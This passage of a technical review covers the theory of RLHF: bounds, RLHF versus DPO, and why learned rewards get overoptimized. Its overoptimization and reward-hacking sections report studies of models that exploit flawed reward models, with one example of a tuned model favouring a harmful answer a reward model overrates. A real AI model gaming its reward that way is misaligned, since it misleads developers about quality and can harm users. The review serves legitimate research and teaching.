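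The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ arises because, when rewards run from 0 to 1, the optimum of the penalized objective can make an answer at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model. Any answer the tuned model favours will therefore eventually appear in samples from the reference model. This takes few samples at $\beta = 1$, where the factor is 2.7, but may take very many at $\beta = 0.1$, where it is 22,000.

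Wu and colleagues state all the constants in their companion theorem for data collected in advance, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose there are a million candidate reward functions, the data come from the reference model itself, and the developer wants a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The theorem then requires about 20,000 comparisons at $\beta = 1$ and 13 trillion at $\beta = 0.1$.

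This theorem does not contradict the four-answer instance, in which a greedy policy never recovers. Wu and colleagues require the data to include every answer that the reference model might give, and in that instance nobody compares answer 4. If the reference model can give answer 4, their coverage coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Bounds of the same order also hold for preferences that no single reward can describe, including cyclic ones. The benchmark is then the policy that does best against its strongest opponent.

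Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling in simulations with six possible answers, not on a language model. Greedy sampling performed about as well as the optimistic algorithms, with slightly higher regret in the long run. They set $\beta$ to 1, so the exponential factor was only 2.7.

### RLHF against DPO

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods by bounding the loss of each from above and below. They assume Bradley-Terry raters, linear rewards between 0 and 1, and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalization. For their main comparison they also assume exact optimization. If $d_R$ is the number of reward features and $d_P$ the number of policy features, the statistical part of the loss is of order

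$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \;\text{ for RLHF} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\;\text{ for DPO},$$

leaving out coverage and other constants.

With 4,096 features of each kind and 50,000 comparisons, the bound for RLHF is 0.29. The bound for DPO is 0.82 at $\beta = 0.1$, the same 0.29 at $\beta = 0.29$, and 0.08 at $\beta = 1$. But a large $\beta$ also holds the model back from the best answers. Nika and colleagues add a term for this of up to $\beta$ times the divergence of the best policy from the reference model. In the earlier example with two answers, always giving the better one has a divergence of 1.61, so at $\beta = 1$ the extra term could reach 1.61, more than the whole range of rewards. RLHF can in theory remove this term by setting $\beta$ to zero, but DPO cannot, because its bound divides by $\beta$.

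These orders of magnitude are more useful for ranking the methods than for guaranteeing anything. Nika and colleagues use the lemma of Zhu and colleagues with the correct exponent. Even at the smallest weight limit that allows a reward of 1, the constant multiplies RLHF's 0.29 by 9.5. The resulting bound of 2.7 is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1.

Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is not linear but differs from some linear reward by at most $\epsilon$ on any answer. RLHF then has an additional loss of up to $2\epsilon$ that more data cannot remove. Because DPO never fits a linear reward, reducing $\beta$ as the data grow can shrink its additional loss. This advantage depends on policies that can represent the right behaviour, and on a loss function with its own failures. The paper has no experiments to support the comparison and leaves a large-scale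 test to future work.

### Generalization bounds from 2026

A generalization bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model does on new cases than on its training cases. Two groups published such bounds for RLHF in early 2026 and made opposite choices about what to simplify.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, leave out preference learning by assuming that the algorithm already has access to the true reward. They also assume that this reward is linear and that only the number of training prompts $n$ is limited. They use algorithmic stability, which means they bound how much the result for any prompt can change when a single training prompt is replaced. If the change is always small, the policy can't have overfit to particular prompts.

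The resulting loss is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithms, and does not grow with the number of features. To prove this, Li and colleagues assume that the training prompts cover nearly all the directions in which features vary, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Unlike most of the other theorists, they analyse ordinary training algorithms instead of assuming an exact optimum. Their guarantee of the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate requires about $n^2$ steps of gradient ascent on the full data set, or about $n^4$ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. For 50,000 prompts, that is about 2.5 billion steps or 6 billion billion steps, respectively. Li and colleagues tested the predicted rates in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions.

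In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) keep the learned reward and do not require it to be linear. They bound the difference between the score that developers measure in training and the true value of the penalized objective, and divide that difference into three errors.

The sampling error comes from using a limited number of prompts and answers. For a fixed policy, with 50,000 prompts, four answers to each, $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios clipped at ±10, the formula from Tang and colleagues gives an error of at most 0.03 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, which is small enough to be informative. For a policy that developers have chosen using the data, they use PAC-Bayes methods, which add a term that grows as training moves the parameters further from a distribution fixed in advance.

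The clipping error arises because developers cut off extreme log-ratios when they estimate the KL penalty. It doesn't disappear with more data.

The reward shift error arises because developers fit the reward model to answers from earlier models and then apply it to answers from the new one. Tang and colleagues bound this error by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new model's answers have moved from that distribution, and some algorithms penalize it instead of the KL divergence. In the example with two answers, where tuning raises the probability of $B$ from 0.20 to 0.65, the multiplier is 1.5. But if the new model gives only answers to which the old one assigned a total probability of 1 in 10,000, the multiplier is at least 100. With a root-mean-square error of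 0.1, the bound is then at least 10, on a scale that ends at 1. Developers can't calculate the bound, because the reward model's error depends on the true reward, which they can't determine from comparisons.

### Loss against the raters' own reward

In all these theorems, success is defined by the raters' reward. Zhu and colleagues define the true reward as the "ground-truth reward provided by a human", and the same reward generates the choices in the data. If raters share an error, it becomes part of the true reward.

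Suppose a correct but tentative answer has a real usefulness of 1, and a wrong but confident answer has a real usefulness of 0. The raters cannot check the facts, and they all credit the confident answer with an extra 1.5, so they perceive rewards of 1 and 1.5. They pick the confident answer 62% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a gap of 0.5. With enough comparisons, the fitted gap converges to 0.5 and the greedy policy always gives the wrong answer. This policy has zero suboptimality under the theorems' definition, which uses the perceived reward, but it loses 1 unit of real usefulness, the largest loss possible.

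All five shared assumptions can hold in this example, because the theorems take the reward that raters perceive to be the true one. Pessimism doesn't help, because it lowers the scores of answers whose rewards the data leave uncertain. After 50,000 comparisons of these two answers, two standard errors are about 0.02, far too little to offset a gap of 0.5.

The extensions have the same problem. Nika and colleagues allow for a reward that the model cannot represent, but they still measure loss against the reward that raters express. Wu and colleagues use more general preferences and don't assume a reward, but they still define the best policy as the one that raters prefer. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that the algorithm, because it is stable, will pass on any societal biases in the training data to the deployed model, and they call for rigorous audits of the data.

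## Overoptimization: which came first, the theorem or the observation

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now better known as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure." Overoptimization is the same effect in a learned reward. Engineers observed it in game-playing agents in 2017 and in language models by 2020. Some theorems about imperfect rewards predate the language-model results, but they do not concern rewards learned from comparisons.

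### Agents that exploited their rewards

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using people's comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley went on forever. Christiano and colleagues explained that the agent's behaviour moves away from what the early comparisons covered, so the reward model "captures only part of the true reward". To prevent this, they kept collecting comparisons throughout training.

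In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (November 2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The agents kept exploiting the reward model only when the feedback had stopped.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models and raised the same worry about it. They used a KL penalty partly to keep the model within the range where its reward was valid. They also pointed out that a reward model trained only on the original model's text would have to score the fine-tuned model's text, and they collected fresh comparisons during training to prevent this. So by September 2019 engineers knew the likely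 cause and were using two remedies, neither of which they had derived from a theorem.

A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured the failure itself. They trained a series of models against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Raters compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Models that had drifted a little from the reference model wrote better summaries. With more drift, the raters' preferences fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. Stiennon and colleagues blamed the reward model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of comparisons it was trained on. Overoptimization in preference-tuned language models had therefore been observed by September 2020.

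### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human raters would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and fitted "proxy" reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

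They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Best-of-$n$ involves no training, and its divergence from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average gold score set to zero, the fitted curves are

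$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ the later loss, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks when choosing from about 150 answers and loses all of its gain at 24 million.

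One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was higher, 0.90 against 0.23, but its gold score was −0.34. Scores on a single question are noisy, however, and the best of 30,000 answers, about a pothole, had a higher gold score than "A sponge".

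Larger proxies gave better results, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of proxy size. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose faster at high divergence than their fits implied. The coefficients varied less regularly with the number of comparisons than with the proxy's size. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right near the start of training. The gold model also stands in for raters who are never wrong, which leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

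### General theorems about imperfect rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues published *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* in 2017, a month before Christiano and colleagues published their paper. They assume that an agent sees a reward that may differ from the true one in some states, and they measure regret in true reward. Their first theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret. To prove it, they pair each world with another in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ but the corruption keeps the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

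This result has no bearing on overoptimization, because it applies equally to an agent that ignores its reward. Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent that maximizes the observed reward can suffer nearly the largest possible regret even when only a limited number of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common. This second finding is a conditional warning. It came before the language-model failure and has the right direction, but nobody could have counted the bad answers that a reward model would score highly. Everitt and colleagues proposed choosing at random among options that look good, which may help if the good options far outnumber the corrupt ones.

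In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, two of which matter most here. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the "regressional" kind results from an imperfect correlation between proxy and goal, and the "extremal" kind results from optimizing beyond the range in which that correlation holds.

Gao and colleagues worked out what the regressional kind implies. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true reward of an answer with proxy score $c$ is then

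$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. The proxy score is too high, but a higher score still means a better answer on average, so expected quality never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to the extremal kind. As a general principle, the extremal kind is compatible with any result, because if quality falls, the model has left the range in which the correlation holds, and if quality keeps rising, the model is still within it. Neither principle is graded above "no bearing".

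### Rewards that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved the theorem that most resembles the observed curve. They presented it in December 2020, three months after the summarization result. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a designer gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them.

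Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table follows one possible path, with illustrative starting values.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
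|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Proxy's optimum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The main theorem assumes that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each further gain in an attribute is worth less and less relative to the resources it takes. Under the theorem's assumption, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute ends with utility below any given level, whichever algorithm is used, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

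The theorem doesn't concern learned preferences. A reward model reads the whole answer, and no designer decides what it will ignore. But Gao and colleagues saw a resemblance between reward models and proxies that don't depend on relevant features, and they described the curves in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's toy environments as "very similar" to their own. On that generous reading, the theorem is a later explanation of overoptimization. Omission can't fully explain it, however, since *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework and finds that catastrophic proxies can exist even when the agent cares about every attribute that people do.

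### Poor coverage

In 2020 and 2021, theorists of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed data set, studied what happens when the data cover good behaviour poorly. They generally assumed that the data contained rewards rather than comparisons. They found that a greedy policy can choose poorly tested options that look good by luck, and that pessimism can prevent this if the data cover the best policy. Zhu and colleagues later found the same problem and solution for comparisons.

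Suppose one well-tested answer has a known reward of 1, and its rivals all have a true reward of 0 but only one rating each, with a standard error of 1. Picking the answer with the highest estimated reward gives the wrong choice 16% of the time with one rival and 82% of the time with ten. Going from one rival to ten also raises the chosen answer's average estimated reward from 1.1 to 1.6, while its average true reward falls from 0.84 to 0.18.

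This work is a later explanation, because it supports a cause that Ziegler and colleagues had already named. It only partly fits Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the gold labels contained no random error. The proxies in those experiments went wrong because of what the data left out and what a small network could represent. Zhu and colleagues published their version for comparisons in January 2023, three months after Gao and colleagues' measurements, so it is also at most a later explanation.

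### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) appeared online a month before Gao and colleagues' paper. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions can avoid this only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. The theorem covers any reward function on a finite problem, learned or not, and they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

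The condition is so strict that even harmless proxies fail it. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1.2 and 2. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. But a policy that always gives the middle answer has a proxy score of 1.2 and a true reward of 1, while one that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time gets 1.1 on both. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Yet exact optimization with a weakening KL penalty would keep raising the true reward toward its maximum, because it always shifts probability toward better answers.

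The theorem therefore does not predict whether quality will fall in training. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, in which reward hacking means that the optimized policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. Under this definition, a model that improves and then loses half of that gain has overoptimized without hacking its reward.

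### A geometric account

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) appeared a year after Gao and colleagues' paper and explained the rise and fall in true reward with geometry. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy reward's direction until it hits a face, then along that face. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises at first, but it may fall as the policy moves along the face.

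With one prompt and three answers, the solid is a triangle. Suppose the proxy scores of the answers are 0, 2 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 3 and 2. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time has a true reward of 1.67. If it moves straight along the proxy's direction until it stops giving the worst answer, it gives the second answer 40% of the time and the third 60%, for a true reward of 2.4. Increasing the proxy score as far as possible from there means always giving the third answer, which lowers the true reward to 2.0.

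Karwowski and colleagues prove that a developer who knows an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward can stop training before the true reward falls. Their rule ends training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, the angle is 38 degrees, and the rule stops training at a true reward of 2.4. A developer who believed the angle was below 19 degrees would train for longer and end at 2.0. If the proxy were exactly right, a developer who allowed for 38 degrees would stop at 2.6 and miss the available 3.

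Their experiments used small artificial worlds with randomly drawn rewards, not preferences. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This explanation came after overoptimization had been observed, and is the only one here with an explicit rule for when to stop.

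| Date | Work | Contribution | Grade for overoptimization in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Everitt and colleagues | Theorems on corrupt rewards | No bearing (unlimited corruption); conditional warning (limited corruption) |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Observation in games | |
| 2018 | Manheim and Garrabrant | Four mechanisms | No bearing |
| November 2018 | Ibarz and colleagues | Observation in games | |
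| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Observation in language models | |
| December 2020 | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Theorem on omitted attributes | Later explanation, on a generous reading |
| 2020–2021 | Offline reinforcement learning | Theorems on coverage | Later explanation |
| September 2022 | Skalse and colleagues | Theorem on hackability | No bearing |
| October 2022 | Gao and colleagues | Measured curves in language models | |
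| January 2023 | Zhu and colleagues | Theorems on comparisons | At most a later explanation |
| October 2023 | Karwowski and colleagues | Geometric theorem and stopping rule | Later explanation |

### Whether the general warnings should count

A defender of theory could argue that these grades are too harsh, because the central idea was published well before September 2020. Goodhart had stated it informally, and Everitt and colleagues had shown how badly an agent could do by maximizing a reward that is wrong in only a few places. Anyone who took this work seriously would have expected a frozen reward model to fail under enough optimization. They would also have expected the failure with any algorithm, whereas a fitted curve describes only the systems it was fitted to. The failure did appear with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling.

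But a developer in 2020 could have done little with the warning. It gave no threshold for "enough pressure", which might have meant choosing among ten answers or ten million, so a developer who saw no decline could always conclude that it was still to come. It also didn't indicate how large the decline would be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem allows an unlimited loss, but in their own example, where attributes cannot fall below zero, utility falls by about a quarter from its starting value.

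The remedies were no more usable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer who keeps updating the proxy can guarantee improvement only by knowing which attributes matter most at each moment and how far the robot can safely move before the next update. If the robot may waste resources, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately. Christiano and colleagues had already recommended continual feedback in 2017, based on an experiment.

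The reply is the stronger argument. The general warnings predicted the direction, but the closest thing to a forecast came from curve-fitting. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it held. Repeating this would require a gold model, which nobody has for real human preferences, and fitting the coefficients again for each new system. Theory did not produce a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data until 2026, when Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

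## Why the penalty for drifting did not prevent overoptimization

The KL penalty reduces overoptimization but doesn't reliably prevent it. *Correlated Proxies* tested the penalty in an RLHF experiment where a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. Training without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it slightly, to 16.81. But the experimenters found the best penalty strength by checking the true reward, which developers can't do. The summarization models of Stiennon and colleagues were all trained with a KL penalty, and those that drifted far still got worse.

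Recent results are similar. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a KL penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter model's evaluation score from 26.3% to 52.8%, but raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's score only from 12.8% to 16.9%. Overoptimization still occurs. In one run in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but the later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

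Theorists have explained the penalty's weakness in three ways: the comparisons contain too little information about rare answers, the reward model's errors are occasionally enormous, or KL divergence is the wrong measure of drift.

### Small average errors can hide large ones

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas summarizes a 2025 conference paper written with a team that includes Leon Lang and Joar Skalse. The team studies "error-regret mismatch", in which a reward model is accurate on its training distribution but the best policy for that model is far from optimal under the true reward. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below $\epsilon$ leads to a policy whose suboptimality is below a chosen limit.

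Any distribution that includes every possible answer is safe if $\epsilon$ is small enough. But the $\epsilon$ that guarantees safety shrinks with the probability of the rarest answer, so for a language model it is far too small to reach. For a fixed $\epsilon$, a distribution is unsafe if some bad policy mostly gives answers that rarely appear in the data. The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Harmful answers can come in countless styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be almost absent from the data. If there are 200 such styles with no answers in common, at least one must make up 0.5% of the data or less.

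A version of this result also holds for RLHF with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, and every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. Then some reward model predicts raters' choices almost perfectly on the reference model's answers, yet the policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective with that reward model is far from optimal by the true reward.

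Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million. The harmful answer has a true reward of 0, and all the others have 1. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives the harmful one 2.6. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by $e^{1.6/0.1}$, or 8.9 million. The tuned model therefore gives it 90% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.1. The reward model's average error on the reference model's answers is only 2.6 millionths. If developers sample 50,000 pairs of answers to this prompt, there is a 90% chance that the harmful answer never appears.

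Making the harmful answer rarer before tuning offers little protection, because the KL penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, a score only 0.7 higher would be enough for the tuned model to give it just as often.

The theorem shows that such a reward model exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Lukas acknowledges that the analysis treats reward learning as a black box, and that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The theorem's conditions probably hold for almost every language model, including those that preference training has improved. Because the theorem is compatible with both success and failure, it cannot be used to predict whether a particular model will overoptimize, but it is still a good reason not to treat a low test error as proof of safety. For training without a penalty, the team also derives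 an exact test of whether a distribution is safe. The test is a set of linear inequalities, and computing them requires the true reward.

The assumption that fails is coverage, and an experiment supports this explanation better than a worst-case proof does. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one fine-tuned to give low scores to answers poorly covered by its training data. Adding a KL penalty gave much better results with the ordinary reward model but worse results with the pessimistic one. We would expect this if the main danger were overestimated scores for unfamiliar answers.

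### When errors are extreme

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the learned reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and studies how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as $t$ grows. Financial returns are an example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

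Kwa and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. They construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of answers that score above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward, no matter how high $t$ is.

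The table applies this construction with $c = 10$ to a heavy-tailed distribution, where the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a light-tailed one, where that probability is $e^{-t}$. Divergences are in nats (natural-logarithm units).

| Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | Order-2 Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
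| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 18.4 |

With the heavy tail, the average error rises by about 15 in both rows, but the KL divergence falls almost to zero as the threshold rises. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model has almost the same average utility. The learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the answers get no better. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

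The paper also proves a reassuring result for the case where error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. Average utility under the optimal policy then grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Together the two theorems predict when a KL penalty should and shouldn't work, which is unusual in this literature.

Kwa and colleagues then measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores for random text looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text. An outlier made Starling's scores for random text ambiguous, but Llama's text is more like what a language model would produce in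 training.

Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring text with a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its probability under Llama was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Picking the best of 1.7 million ordinary samples would give the same divergence. They concluded that the reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, though they couldn't rule out extreme scores that their search had missed.

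If the error were also independent of utility, overoptimization should not occur in such models, but Gao and colleagues had already measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on utility, since answers with large errors may have features that make them worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones.

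One of their examples shows how easily dependence between the error and true quality can undo the guarantee. True quality follows the standard normal distribution. The reward model scores answers exactly, except that it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to those whose quality is between −1 and 1. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality, and all the tails are light. But nearly every answer that scores above 8 is a mediocre one with a large positive error, because that combination is about a hundred billion times more likely than a true quality above 8.

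Neither theorem applies to the overoptimization observed so far, because the reward models don't seem to have heavy tails and the independence assumption is probably false. The heavy-tail theorem is a warning about future reward models if their tails are heavier. Developers can measure typical scores before training, but they can't be sure about extremes they have never sampled. Even if the tails are heavy, the dangerous policy is only one of many with a high score, and training might not find it.

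On this account the algorithm is at fault, because a different penalty or reward could limit the effect of the same errors. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large probability ratios more heavily. They prove that limiting this divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the table, the Rényi divergence rises with the threshold while KL falls. The Rényi penalty also performed better in their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model.

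A simpler remedy is to bound the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) converts scores to a range from 0 to 1 and attributes its stable training to this. But bounding can cause its own errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to care about huge gains or losses.

### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong divergence even when errors are modest. They measure how well the reference model's answers cover a policy $\pi$ by its expected probability ratio,

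$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. The single-policy coverage coefficient is $C^\pi$ for the policy that the developer is aiming at. The all-policy coefficient is the largest $C^\pi$ among all the policies that training could produce, so it is usually much larger. These coefficients are numerical versions of partial and global coverage.

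Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.001 under the reference model and tuning raises it to 0.5. The probabilities of the other answers fall in proportion. The KL divergence is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 2.8 \text{ nats},$$

while the expected probability ratio is

$$0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5 \times \frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 250.$$

Raising an answer's probability from 0.063 to 1 is a very different change with the same KL divergence. The table compares the two changes for a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the reference model's answers.

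| Change in probability | KL divergence | Expected probability ratio | Largest possible average error after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 2.8 | 250 | 1.6 |
| 0.063 to 1 | 2.8 | 16 | 0.4 |

The last column gives the bound of Tang and colleagues, which here is 0.1 times the square root of the expected ratio. An answer that makes up 0.1% of the data can have an error of 3.2 without raising the root-mean-square error above 0.1. Tuning raises its share to half of all answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty for this change is 0.28, far too little to offset a possible overestimate of 1.6.

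A penalty of $\beta C^\pi$ is large enough to limit overoptimization. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$, the largest possible overestimate minus the penalty is $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi} - \beta C^\pi$, which never exceeds $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$, however far the policy drifts. With $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ both equal to 0.1, this limit is 0.025. Under the same penalty, the reward model would have to overrate the one-in-a-million answer by about 100,000 to make it half of all answers, which would raise the average error on the data to 0.1 instead of a few millionths.

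Huang and colleagues build this idea into DPO. Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), replaces the logarithm of each probability ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus its logarithm:

$$\log z \;\longrightarrow\; z + \log z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The method also clips extreme values. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra behind DPO. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum under the new penalty makes an answer at most roughly 11 times as probable as before, compared with 22,000 times under the KL penalty.

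For a suitable $\beta$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learned policy falls short of a target policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\text{constant} \times V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest true reward, $V$ limits the reward gaps that the policies imply, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry raters, a policy class containing the optimum of the penalized objective, and pairs of answers sampled from the reference model. The bound depends on coverage of only the target policy, whereas comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the all-policy coefficient.

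With a million policies, 50,000 comparisons, $R = 1$, $V = 2$, 95% confidence and the constant set to 1, the bound is 0.38 for a target with a coefficient of 2 and 4.3 for one with a coefficient of 250. The second bound is useless because rewards cannot exceed 1.

### What the data cannot settle

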